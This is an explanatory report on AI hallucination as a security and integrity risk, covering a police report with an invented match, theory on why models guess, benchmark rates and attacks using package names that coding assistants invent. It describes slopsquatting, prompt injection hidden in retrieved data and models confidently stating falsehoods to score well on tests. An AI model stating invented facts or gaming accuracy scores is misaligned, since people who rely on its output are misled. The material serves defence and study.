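# Hallucination and output integrity as security risks in generative AI: what guidance asks organisations to plan for, and how well people catch the errors

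## What hallucination and output integrity mean, and why security bodies deal with them

Generative AI systems, which produce text, code and images on request, sometimes present false statements as fact. In October 2025, West Midlands Police gave a local safety group a report on whether supporters of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv should attend a match in Birmingham, England. The report described a match against West Ham United in November 2023 as the club's most recent in Britain, but that match never took place. The most senior level of the force had approved the report, and the group's chair had said the group would rely on it when it reconsidered its earlier advice to keep the supporters out.

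In *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups* (2026), Sir Andy Cooke, the chief inspector of constabulary, reports that one interviewee said the invented match came from a search with Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant. The chief constable had told Cooke that the force used no AI in preparing the report. The force did not mention the match in its briefing on the day the safety group first advised the ban. But Cooke writes that the report's inaccuracies would already have been in the commanders' minds when they decided what to recommend, so the error may have influenced the ban indirectly. The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), which like Cooke's report describes no attacker, concludes that the force "failed to do even basic due diligence" and that senior officers had repeated inaccurate claims from Copilot to the safety group and to Parliament.

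### Kinds of error

The invented match is a hallucination, meaning output that a model presents as fact but that is false, unsupported or in conflict with its source material. The model in such tools is usually a large language model (LLM), a program that generates text by predicting the next word from patterns in its training text. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) prefers the word confabulation. The generative AI volume of NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024) defines this to include content that is false, diverges from the user's input, or contradicts what the system generated earlier in the same context. NIST also notes that commenters have objected that "hallucination" credits a machine with human traits.

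The West Ham match was a false claim about the world. An answer can also be unfaithful to a document the user supplied. NIST gives the example of a confabulated summary of patient reports that leads a doctor to the wrong diagnosis or treatment. An answer can also contradict itself, say by giving a notice period of 30 days on one page and 60 on another.

Each of these errors takes different evidence to expose. Only an outside source, such as a fixture list, can show that a match never happened. Finding a misstatement in a summary of a patient report requires comparing it with the original, while a contradiction is visible in the text alone. An answer that passes one of these checks may still fail another. A summary can repeat the mistakes of a faulty report exactly, or it can add a fact that is true but absent from the report. The claim that a tool "rarely hallucinates" is therefore hard to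 interpret without knowing which errors the test counted. The model's own explanation is poor evidence, since NIST warns that outputs may include confabulated reasoning or citations that appear to justify a wrong answer.

Invented content is not always a hallucination. A user who asks for a short story isn't asking for facts, and NIST observes that invented content is often what users want in images, audio and video. Hallucination also involves no intent to deceive. *New sources of inaccuracy*, an article in the Harvard journal *Misinformation Review*, contrasts the statistical origin of hallucinations with human misinformation, where researchers look for cognitive bias, motivated reasoning or an intent to mislead.

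### Integrity without an attacker

Information security traditionally protects confidentiality, integrity and availability. Confidentiality means only authorised people can read the information, and availability means the system works when people need it. The security technologist Bruce Schneier, in *Integrity in a World of AI*, calls integrity the most elusive of the three and, now that AI systems act on data, the most important.

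Textbooks tend to explain all three in terms of an adversary. *Security and Privacy*, a chapter on software with machine-learning components, defines an integrity attack as an attempt by a malicious actor to manipulate data or a system's decisions. By that definition, the police report involved no security failure.

Schneier's *The Age of Integrity* distinguishes two senses of integrity. In the narrow sense, nobody has tampered with the data in storage or in transit. In the broad sense, the data is correct and accurate from collection through every later use, which covers inadvertent mistakes as well as malice. He compares this to privacy. A website that leaves personal data exposed has suffered a breach even if nobody looked, and a system that fails to guarantee the accuracy of its data has suffered an integrity breach even if nobody manipulated it. He adds that computers already contain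 many safeguards of this kind, such as the undo button and the routines that detect disk errors and lost network packets, and these work whether or not there is an attacker.

Schneier does not discuss hallucination in the essay, but the broad definition covers it. If the police had protected their report with a digital signature, which reveals any later change to a file, the signature would have been valid, because the false sentence reached the safety group exactly as written. The report lost its integrity in the broad sense as soon as the invented match went in, but kept it in the narrow sense.

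Output integrity means that an AI system's output is accurate, traceable to its sources and unaltered when a person or program relies on it. The police report was inaccurate, and it also fell short on traceability, since the chief constable did not give the inspectors the same origin as another interviewee. Cooke also found that some of the report's material had never passed through the force's dedicated intelligence structure.

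NIST uses a wider term, information integrity, for information that people can trust, verify and link to its original source, and applies it to how information spreads through society. Threats to it include deepfakes, propaganda and the unintended spread of confabulations. One of NIST's examples is a synthetic image of an explosion at the Pentagon that briefly moved the stock market. Output integrity is the narrower concern of an organisation checking its own reports and code.

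### Reliance on false output

A false answer does harm when a person or a program relies on it. Automation bias is the tendency to defer to an automated system and discount evidence against it, and NIST warns that it can make the risk from confabulation worse. Overreliance is accepting AI output that is wrong, while underreliance is rejecting output that is right. Underreliance is also a problem because experts who are needlessly averse to these systems lose the benefit of them.

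Security bodies use "overreliance" a little more loosely. The Cyber Security Centre for the Isle of Man's *Artificial intelligence overreliance* describes a vulnerability that arises when people or systems treat a model's output as correct "without appropriate checks". By that wording, someone who checks nothing is over-relying even when the answer is right. The narrower meaning is easier to measure, since a researcher can plant errors and count how many of them people accept. A related measure, the detection rate, is the share of a draft's errors that a reviewer or checking tool finds.

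Some remedies apply before anyone relies on an answer. Grounding ties the answer to supplied or retrieved documents that a reader can check. Abstention means the model declines to answer instead of guessing.

There may also be no person checking the output before it is acted on. An agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools, such as running code or sending messages. Digital Watch's *Joint cybersecurity agencies publish guidance on secure adoption of agentic AI* explains that such systems interact with other systems and take steps towards defined goals with more autonomy than conventional software. When an agent gets a customer's account details wrong and issues a refund as a result, nobody has had the chance to question the error. Improper output handling, a related fault in ordinary software, means passing model output to another program without validating or neutralising it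 first. This is dangerous even when the output contains no factual error, because harmless-looking text may act as a command in the program that receives it.

Unlike hallucination, prompt injection needs an attacker, or at least text from someone else. That text changes a model's input so that the model behaves in ways its developer did not intend. The attacker may type the instructions directly or, as NIST describes, hide them in data that the system is likely to retrieve. The result can be a false answer that looks just like an accidental one. *Misinformation Vulnerability in LLM*, a guide from the training company SecureFlag, therefore treats prompt injection as a separate cause and uses "misinformation" for the resulting failure, in which a false statement drives a harmful decision or action.

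### The dispute over whether hallucination is a security risk

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation that publishes lists of software risks, makes the boldest claim. Its *LLM09:2025 Misinformation* describes misinformation as "a core vulnerability" for applications that rely on LLMs, and names hallucination as one of its major causes, alongside biased training data and incomplete information. OWASP uses the term for credible but wrong or unsupported output that influences a human decision, a workflow or an agent's action, whether or not anyone meant to deceive. The wording about workflows and agents comes from the August 2026 edition, as reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*.

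OWASP supports the claim with two scenarios, the first more persuasive than the second. In the first, attackers learn which non-existent software packages coding assistants tend to recommend, and publish malicious code under those names. Few security engineers would object to calling that a vulnerability. In the second, a company offers a medical chatbot that is not accurate enough, patients are harmed and the company loses a lawsuit. OWASP calls this a "safety and security breakdown" that needed no malicious attacker. But nobody gains access to anything, and the losses are medical, financial and reputational, so this is a security failure only in the broad sense of integrity.

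National agencies have mostly listed hallucination among security risks without arguing that it belongs there. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre named it, along with prompt injection and training data poisoning, as a flaw under the heading of cyber security risks in *AI and cyber security*, its February 2024 guide for managers. *Engaging with Artificial Intelligence*, a joint guide from Australian and US agencies, did much the same, according to ExecutiveGov, which covers US government contracting. Listing hallucination shows that an agency wants managers to think about it, but not that the agency regards a wrong answer as a security incident.

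NIST's generative AI profile instead lists "Confabulation" and "Information Security" as separate entries among its twelve risks. The security entry covers easier cyberattacks and a larger attack surface. It mentions the integrity of training data, code and model weights (the numbers a model learns in training), but not the integrity of outputs. NIST also tags each risk with the qualities of trustworthy AI that it threatens. Both risks carry the tags "Safe" and "Valid and Reliable", but only information security carries "Secure and Resilient". A footnote suggests grouping confabulation with technical or model risks and information security with misuse by humans. NIST offers this as only "one possible way" to sort the risks and adds that some of them cut across the groups, so the profile gives organisations no reason to keep their security teams from working on confabulation.

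Some practitioners go further and see hallucination as a matter of quality. *LLM Misinformation and Overreliance (LLM09:2025)*, a guide for security testers on the software platform Tessl, treats hallucination as a behaviour of models. It reserves the word "finding", a tester's term for a reportable fault, for a product that takes important action on unverified output. Practitioners who voted on OWASP's 2026 list may agree. They ranked misinformation near the bottom, although it ranked near the top in the record of actual incidents, according to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security vendor's analysis. The vote does not show why. Invicti suspects that many teams still picture a chatbot talking to a person and have not adjusted to agents, which is at least as plausible as a principled view about quality.

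There is a practical case for treating wrong answers as a quality problem. Security teams model adversaries, restrict access and patch flaws, none of which would have helped the police check whether a football match took place. Logging every wrong answer as a security incident would also make those caused by an attacker harder to find. But a quality team that tests for average accuracy may never consider what happens when somebody deliberately exploits a predictable error, or when one rare error reaches a tool that can delete records.

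Much of the disagreement goes away once the model is considered separately from the system around it. A missing check in the system is a vulnerability even though the model's error can still be classed as a quality defect. SecureFlag says the core risk is that people or programs trust incorrect output and act on it, for example by issuing an unauthorised refund, wrongly granting a permission or skipping a safety check. A security team would investigate any of these, whatever the cause.

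In the remaining cases, such as the medical chatbot and the police report, the output only informs a person. The label matters less there than whether someone is responsible for checking the output. Cooke found that the commander responsible for intelligence had no part in preparing the police report. He also identified many other inaccuracies, including a figure of 5,000 Dutch officers when the force's own records showed about 2,000, and concluded that confirmation bias had shaped the force's case. A check that caught only AI errors would have left much of the report wrong.

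### Four kinds of guidance

Documents on planning for false output differ in how binding they are, though discussions of "what the rules require" often treat them alike. NIST's AI framework offers a method "intended for voluntary use", which NIST expects organisations to fit to their own goals, resources and tolerance of risk. NIST has also released a preliminary draft of a Cyber AI Profile, which it says focuses on securing AI systems, using AI in cyber defence and thwarting attacks that use AI.

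Agency advice comes from government bodies with expertise in cyber security, and it also carries no penalty of its own. The NCSC guide gives boards questions to ask their staff, such as what the worst outcome would be if a machine-learning tool failed. It also says that the burden of using AI safely should not fall on individual users, who typically lack the expertise, and that developers should take responsibility for their customers' security.

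OWASP (2026) calls its Top 10 for LLM applications "community-driven" and credits hundreds of AI security experts with developing it. A community risk list based on practitioners' judgement can be updated quickly when new kinds of failure appear, but its ranking partly reflects what those experts worry about, and OWASP has no authority to enforce it.

Law binds everyone within its scope. The European Union's AI Act is the main example here, and regulators can fine organisations that break it. Older law can also apply. OWASP cites a successful lawsuit against Air Canada over misinformation from the airline's chatbot. A customer can also make a voluntary framework binding on a supplier by writing it into a contract.

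How binding a document is does not show whether its advice works. OWASP recommends human oversight, with reviewers trained to avoid overreliance, but does not say what share of errors these reviewers catch. The AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems regardless of that share.

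## Why models state false things confidently, and how often they do so now

How much checking AI output needs depends partly on how often models are wrong, and about what. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give the fullest account of the causes in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI. Kalai and colleagues argue that models learn to produce false statements in pretraining, when developers fit them to a very large body of text. Developers then refine the models' behaviour in post-training, often with the aim of reducing hallucinations, but Kalai and colleagues argue that this stage fails to remove them because most tests reward guessing.

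### From predicted words to false statements

During pretraining, a model learns to give each possible next word a probability based on the words before it. To write, the software picks a word according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. This training raises the probability of text that resembles the training text, but does not separately measure whether a sentence is true.

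A model completing the sentence "Adam Kalai was born on" gives high probability to a date in the usual format because it has processed many biographies. If Kalai's birthday never appeared in the training text, the model has no basis for preferring any particular day, so it spreads its probability over many. It still has to produce one date, which will look as precise as a correct one. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for this birthday three times, telling it to respond only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong.

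The confident tone probably has the same origin. People who write down a birthday usually know it, so the training text contains few sentences in which someone gives a date and then doubts it. A model that has learned this style will state a date flatly whether the date's probability is 90% or 1%. Readers can't tell from the wording whether the answer is right. The West Ham match in the police report, for example, read like any real fixture.

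Kalai and colleagues' argument applies to any model that developers fit to the overall distribution of a body of text, however the model generates its sentences. They don't blame the word-by-word method itself, noting that people also speak one word at a time.

### A lower bound on errors

Their main theorem compares writing with the task of judging whether a statement is valid. Imagine a pile of statements. Half come from the training text, which the theorem assumes to be free of errors, and half are plausible errors picked at random. Any language model can sort this pile. It labels a statement valid if it gives that statement a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and labels it an error otherwise. The theorem then says:

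err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the share of the model's output that is wrong, and err_iiv is the share of the pile that the model mislabels ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"). |V| is the number of valid statements, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is. The rate at which a model generates errors is at least about twice the rate at which it misjudges validity, minus two corrections that are usually small.

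The factor of two arises because errors make up half of the pile. They share that half equally, so each one has a weight of 1/(2|E|). If the model labels an error valid, it has given that error a probability above 1/|E|, and so generates it more than twice as often as it occurs in the pile. The model can also mislabel a valid statement as an error, by giving it too little probability. Unless the model is badly calibrated, the missing probability goes to false statements.

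Calibration means that probabilities match frequencies, as when it rains on 30% of the days for which a forecaster gives a 30% chance. The theorem needs only a weak form of this, measured by δ, which is the difference between the total probability the model gives to all statements above the threshold and their share of the training text. Pretraining tends to keep δ small, because whenever it isn't zero, a simple rescaling of the model's probabilities would improve its training score.

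For example, a question about someone's birthday has 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", so |V|/|E| is about 0.005. If a model mislabels 10% of the pile and δ is 0.01, the bound is 0.20 − 0.005 − 0.01, so at least 18% of the model's statements about birthdays are false.

The bound doesn't make hallucination inevitable. Kalai and colleagues describe a program that answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator and returns "I don't know" for everything else. It never hallucinates, which is consistent with the theorem because its output matches the distribution of human text very poorly, so its δ is large. OpenAI's plain-language summary, *Why language models hallucinate*, likewise says that models can abstain when uncertain, though their accuracy will never reach 100% because some questions are unanswerable.

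Assuming error-free training text makes the result stronger in one way, because real text contains mistakes that a model can repeat. But the theory's idea of truth is limited. *Innovation* (2026) examines the earlier framework by Kalai and Vempala that the theorem extends, in which a fact is anything that the source documents can contain. Under that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia would hallucinate whenever it stated something absent from Wikipedia, even if the statement were true.

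### Why rare facts are worst

Models seldom misspell words, because spelling follows patterns that recur throughout the training text. But a model can't work out one person's birthday from other people's, so it has the date only if the training text included it.

For arbitrary facts of this kind, Kalai and colleagues also prove that the hallucination rate after pretraining is at least roughly the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a pretrained model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts.

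The proof in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* uses the Good–Turing estimate, which uses the number of things seen exactly once to estimate the chance of encountering something new. If a birdwatcher records 100 birds, and 20 of them belong to species recorded only once, the estimated chance that the next bird will belong to a species not yet on the list is 20%. In the same way, many single mentions in the training text suggest that many questions will concern facts the text never mentioned.

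The full bound subtracts (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of training examples. This term is about 0.12 for a million examples, which would cancel much of a 20% rate, but only about 0.005 for a billion. The bound is therefore informative mainly for models trained on very large datasets.

Models therefore rarely get well-known facts wrong, such as a country's capital or Einstein's birthday, but they are likely to make mistakes about a date that appeared only once, in a single obituary. Much of the information an organisation needs about its own suppliers, staff and contracts will be rare in the training text or absent from it, which is one reason to supply the relevant documents with the question.

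Invented references don't fit this explanation well. Published work usually appears in several places, such as journal pages, reference lists and CVs, so few titles should be one-off facts. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the *Nature* version of their paper, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) suggest that the fault may lie in how models store information. A neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

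Poor representation also explains some errors unrelated to rare facts. DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten attempts to count the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", which has one. Models receive text in chunks, here D/EEP/SEE/K, rather than as single letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before answering, spelled the word letter by letter and got it right.

### Why tests reward guessing

Post-training could teach a model to admit ignorance, and developers have several methods that reduce hallucination. But they usually judge the results by accuracy, the share of all questions that a model gets right. Under that rule, a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score zero. A guess with even a 5% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.05, so guessing scores higher on average than abstaining.

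Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests in 2025 and found that nine marked answers right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". In the tenth, WildBench, a language model grades answers from 1 to 10, but saying "I don't know" may still score lower than a fair answer that contains hallucinations.

Scoring models only on accuracy can rank the less reliable one first. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered slightly more questions correctly than GPT-5-mini. But o4-mini answered almost everything and was wrong on more than three-quarters of the questions, while GPT-5-mini often abstained and made far fewer errors.

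The *Nature* version adds an experiment on the same questions with four leading models of late 2025. Kalai and colleagues had each model answer twice and then judge whether its two answers agreed. The model kept its first answer if they did and abstained if they didn't. Judging by the scores, GPT-5's wrong answers fell from about 44 per 100 questions to 14, while its right answers fell from 49 to 42. Most organisations would welcome that trade-off, but the safer version scores seven points lower on a leaderboard that ranks by accuracy. The other three models also lost accuracy.

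The experiment clearly demonstrates the incentive, but it doesn't measure how much each company relies on accuracy scores when training and selecting its models. The claim that tests cause hallucination to persist therefore rests partly on the reasonable assumption that companies want to rank highly.

### A scoring rule that makes abstention worthwhile

Kalai and colleagues propose that tests should penalise wrong answers and state the penalty in the question. The test-setter picks a confidence threshold, t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points.

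Suppose a model's answer has probability p of being right. Its expected score is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Answering is worthwhile when this expected score is more than zero, the score for abstaining. Multiplying by (1 − t) gives p(1 − t) > t(1 − p). The pt terms cancel, leaving p > t, so the model should answer only when its confidence exceeds the threshold.

With a threshold of t = 0.75, the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The 2025 paper misprints it as 2, and the *Nature* version has 3.) At 80% confidence the expected score is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2, so the model should answer. At 70% it is 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, so the model should abstain. At exactly 75%, answering and abstaining have the same expected score. A threshold of 0.9 raises the penalty to 9 points, and a threshold of zero removes it, which is ordinary accuracy marking.

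Conversely, if a mistake does L times as much harm as a right answer does good, the threshold should be L/(1 + L). Kalai and colleagues contrast a made-up expansion of an acronym, which does little harm, with a made-up weight limit for a lift. No single penalty suits both, so they want the penalty stated in the test.

When the penalty was stated in their experiment, models abstained more as the threshold rose, but they still guessed too often. Without the two-answer check, all four models had negative scores at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better by answering nothing. The check raised every model's score at every penalty tested, so the conflict with accuracy disappeared. A company that writes "answer only if you are sure" into its instructions should expect fewer guesses, but still too many of them. Kalai and colleagues also concede that ordinary marking is closer to everyday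 use in one respect, because people rarely tell a chatbot how confident it should be.

### How often current models guess

Artificial Analysis (2025), an independent firm that tests AI models, built a benchmark called AA-Omniscience on similar reasoning. It has 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics in areas such as law, health, business and software. Its main score, the Omniscience Index, uses the rule above with t = 0.5, so a right answer adds a point, a wrong answer subtracts one and an abstention earns no points. The index runs from −100 to 100.

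The firm also publishes a "hallucination rate". Of the questions a model failed to answer correctly, this is the share on which it gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining. A rate of 50% therefore doesn't mean that half of the model's answers are false.

The table gives recent rates. The September figures come from Artificial Analysis (2026), and the later ones from two of the firm's articles, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026) and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026).

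| Model | Company | Reported | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | September 2026 | 92% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | September 2026 | 51% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | October 2026 | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | October 2026 | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | October 2026 | 4% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | November 2026 | 59% |

The OpenAI and Anthropic figures are for the models' maximum reasoning effort, and the Gemini 4 Carbon figure is for high effort.

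Suppose two models each get 60 of 100 questions right. The first guesses on 59% of the other 40, giving about 24 false answers and 16 abstentions. The second guesses on 4% of them, giving about 2 false answers and 38 abstentions. Someone who relies on every answer gets a false one 24 times in 84 (29%) from the first model and 2 times in 62 (3%) from the second. Both models score 60 when marked on accuracy alone. If each error also loses 3 points, the first scores −12 and the second 54.

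The rate needs to be read alongside accuracy, because a model with a higher rate can give fewer false answers. Out of 100 questions, a model that gets 90 right and the other 10 wrong has a rate of 100%, while one that gets 20 right, gets 16 wrong and declines to answer 64 has a rate of 20%. On Artificial Analysis's leaderboard in September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, 1%, because it declined to answer nearly every question it didn't get right.

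Accuracy on the benchmark has risen. When Google's Gemini 3 Pro led in November 2025, it got 53% of questions right and had a hallucination rate of 88%, or about 41 false answers per 100 questions, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. The best accuracy was 57% in Artificial Analysis's figures from April 2026 and 67% in September, when Claude Fable 5.1 held the record. Fable's index score of 43 implies about 24 false answers per 100 questions.

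Guessing rates have been less steady. OpenAI nearly halved its rate between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra without losing accuracy, but the rate rose again with GPT-6.2 Astra. Leading models released within weeks of each other have rates from 4% to 59%. This spread supports the view that guessing depends heavily on how a company trains its model, and it means buyers can't infer the rate from a model's general ability. The test questions were chosen to be hard, so false answers should be less common in everyday use.

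### Citations and supplied documents

The best-known rates for fabricated citations describe older models. *The Next National Security Challenge Is Research Integrity* (George, 2026) summarises a 2023 study in which researchers asked ChatGPT for literature reviews. The study found that 55% of GPT-3.5's citations and 18% of GPT-4's were fabricated. Among GPT-4's citations of real papers, 24% contained substantive errors, so about 38% of all its citations were either fabricated or substantively wrong.

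The second study, from 2025, found that GPT-4o fabricated about one citation in five. Nearly two-thirds of its citations were either fabricated or contained bibliographic errors. Fabrication was worse for specialised topics than for well-known ones, which suggests that rarity matters for citations, even if it is not the whole explanation. Companies have since replaced all three models, so these percentages are not a sound basis for predicting what a current one will do.

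Models also make errors even when the facts are in documents supplied to them. GDP.pdf, a test by the company Surge AI, measures this using 100 PDF files totalling 4,592 pages. Models must combine evidence from text, tables, charts and footnotes, and their answers are marked against 1,275 criteria written by experts. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting every criterion on 33.2% of tasks, while Claude Fable 5.1 did so on 26.2%.

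GPT-6 Astra failed two-thirds of the tasks, but the failed answers did not necessarily contain hallucinations. Missing a single criterion fails the whole task, and an answer can miss one by leaving out an exclusion in a footnote without stating anything false. For someone relying on a summary of a contract, though, such an omission may do as much damage as an invented claim. The result is a reason not to assume that an answer is complete because the model had the right document.

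### Right once and right every time

All these tests report averages over many questions, but an organisation that automates a task also needs to know whether a model that succeeds today will succeed on the same task tomorrow. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a Google benchmark published in November, measured this with 544 prompts that most people find easy. In one, the model is given a picture of coffee mugs and must count those at the front that have no steam rising from them.

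The prompts come in groups of four: an original and three close variants. Kelly and colleagues ran 18 models on them several times. The five best models were right on 96% to 98% of single tries, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right across repeated tries and all the variants in a group. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, attributes the best result, 92.4%, to GPT-6.2 Astra.

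Much of this gap comes from repetition alone. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get four tries in a row right only 89% of the time. The leading models could do the tasks, since in every group they succeeded at least once in four tries. Across all 18 models, the gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding every time ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points, so one successful demonstration is weak evidence that a model will keep getting a task right.

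The exam probably overstates how often models fail at easy tasks in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept an original prompt only if at least one of five models had failed it at least once in four tries. Visual perception tasks accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning time helped much less with these tasks than with text and symbols. The results therefore matter more to an organisation that uses AI to read scanned forms or charts than to one that uses it to edit prose.

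## How a false output becomes a security failure

The best place to stop a false output depends on who or what acts on it. That could be a programmer installing software, a team investigating a reported flaw, an agent with access to live systems, or a program that takes the model's text as input.

### Invented software packages

Programmers build much of their software from packages, bundles of ready-made code downloaded from public registries. PyPI is the main registry for Python, and npm is the main one for JavaScript. A single command downloads and installs a package, and the installation can run the package author's code on the programmer's computer. Anyone with an email address can publish on either registry, and neither reviews first-time uploads.

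Coding assistants often include install commands in their answers, and sometimes the package named in the command doesn't exist. Normally the command fails and does little harm. In the attack that OWASP describes, someone has already published malicious code under the invented name, so the command installs it. Security researchers call this slopsquatting. The attacker needs no contact with the victim and no access to the model's inner workings.

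*We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024), presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2025, was the first systematic study of the problem. The researchers gave 16 models programming tasks in Python and JavaScript. About half of the tasks were popular questions from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, and a model wrote the rest from descriptions of popular packages. The researchers collected package names from install commands in the 576,000 answers, and also asked each model which packages the task needed. They then checked these names, 2.23 million in all, against lists of every package on the two registries in January 2024.

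About 440,000 of the package names, or 19.7%, were missing from the lists. The rate averaged 21.7% for open-source models and 5.2% for commercial ones, and GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest, at 3.59%. The overall figure is high because 13 of the 16 models were open-source, and the models are now more than two years old. People still cite it as if it were current, as in the August headline *Nearly one in five packages an AI names do not exist* (Churchill, 2026).

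An attacker can exploit an invented package name only if the model produces it again. Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had led to an invented package and ran each one ten more times. The same invented name came back all ten times in 43% of cases, and never in 39%. Making the model always choose its most probable next word didn't eliminate invented names, which suggests that many of them are probable outputs and not products of random sampling. The two-answer check that Kalai and colleagues tested, in which a model abstains if its answers disagree, would therefore miss many of them.

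Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave the same prompts to five newer models in April 2026: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they mentioned didn't exist, depending on the model. DeepSeek's open model did about as well as the commercial ones, so the wide gap between open and commercial models in 2024 has closed among the leading models, but the best rate is no better than GPT-4 Turbo's. These figures come from the study's November version, which checked every name against the live registries. They replace earlier rates of 4.6% to 6.1%, which were calculated with some correct code counted as wrong. Churilov didn't test models released since, or agents that can look up a package before recommending it.

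All five models invented the same 104 package names. Churilov suggests that the models learned from the same tutorials, some of which refer to a package by an informal name, and extend real naming conventions too far. An attacker who registered one of these names could reach customers of four AI companies at once. The registries' rules block some of the names. For instance, four are in a part of npm that belongs to one organisation, where no outsider can publish.

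Attackers have used this technique less than you might expect from these numbers. Of 2,282 names that the models invented in April, someone had registered 25 by November, about 1%. One of the 25 packages contained malware, and npm removed it. Churilov didn't inspect the contents of most of the others, and researchers also register such names to stop attackers from using them. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had previously hosted malware. Churilov's list of shared names was accidentally public for those six months, with no detectable effect on registrations, but the sample was too small to detect anything less than a roughly tenfold rise.

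There is also some evidence that people install packages whose names a model invented, although none of the cases described here has a known victim. In *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations*, Willison reports that the researcher Bar Lanyado published a harmless package under the invented name "huggingface-cli", and it had 30,000 downloads in three months. Download counts include automated scanners, so the number of people who installed it is unknown. Churchill describes a near miss at the software firm Softjourn, where an AI agent recommended a package whose name it had invented and an attacker had already registered. The firm requires staff to check such packages by hand, and the engineer stopped after seeing that its repository was a few days old and had almost no downloads.

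Agents increase the exposure because they install packages themselves. The security firm Bloom estimates that agents install about 70 packages a month on a typical computer and close to 350 on a developer's, usually without review, according to Help Net Security's *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* (2026). Kovacs (2026) reports in *‘HalluSquatting’ Turns AI Hallucinations Into Botnet Delivery Mechanism* that researchers used hallucinated names in July to run their own code through popular AI assistants.

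### Stopping the installation

Installing a package can run its code, so a control has to take effect before the install command runs. The usual advice, to check that the package exists, doesn't stop an attacker who has registered the name, because the package then exists and passes. The check only catches names that nobody has registered, and installing those would have failed anyway.

Schipper (2026), in *Slopsquatting*, looked up four package names that a research paper had given as examples of names invented by models, and found all four on PyPI. One of them, "tabula", is a plain-text table formatter last updated in 2012. A programmer who wants to extract tables from PDF files needs "tabula-py". A useful check therefore covers who published the package, how old it is, how many people use it and whether it does what the programmer needs.

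An approved-package list is a stronger defence. The organisation configures its computers to install only packages that someone has vetted. Any attempt to install a package with an invented name then fails, even if an attacker has registered that name, and nobody has to recognise the malware. However, somebody must vet every new package, and programmers who wait days for approval will look for ways around the list. The list also has to cover agents and tools that download and run a package in one step.

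Pinning a version means recording which release a project uses, so that later installations fetch the same one. This protects a project from a malicious update to a package it already uses, but pinning an invented package preserves the mistake. Pinning can also keep a project on a malicious release of a real package. In September 2026 an attacker took over a maintainer's account and published a malicious release of a legitimate npm package, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign*. The security firm CloudSEK advises treating any project pinned to that release as possibly compromised. The release carried a valid signed record of where it was built, but such a record does not show that the code is safe. It was the latest version for less than 36 minutes, so a rule against installing anything published in the past day would have blocked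 it.

Developers can also reduce how many package names a model invents. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) compares several methods across eight models, including some very small ones. Retrieving relevant documents for the model cut the share of invented Python packages from 24.7% to 11.5%. One method that changes how the model picks its words raised the share to 32.3%. Even the best result leaves about one name in nine invented, so retrieval can't replace a control on installation.

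### False vulnerability reports

Software projects rely on outsiders to report security flaws, and someone has to investigate each report. When a report describes an invented flaw, real flaws wait while the team disproves it. The best-documented case is curl, a tool for transferring data over the internet that has an estimated 30 billion installations and a very small core team.

In slides for a talk, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, examines one false report. It attributed the flaw to a function that didn't exist, described a crash that didn't happen, and included invented output from a debugger, a tool for inspecting a running program. Someone can produce such a report with a prompt or two, but the team takes hours or days to assess a report.

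Stenberg first tried to filter the people submitting reports. According to LWN, a news site covering Linux and open-source software, a form asking reporters to declare their use of AI worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting it. Bans failed because a banned reporter could open a new account the next day. Public shaming helped a little. In early 2026, curl ended its bug bounty, which paid people for finding flaws.

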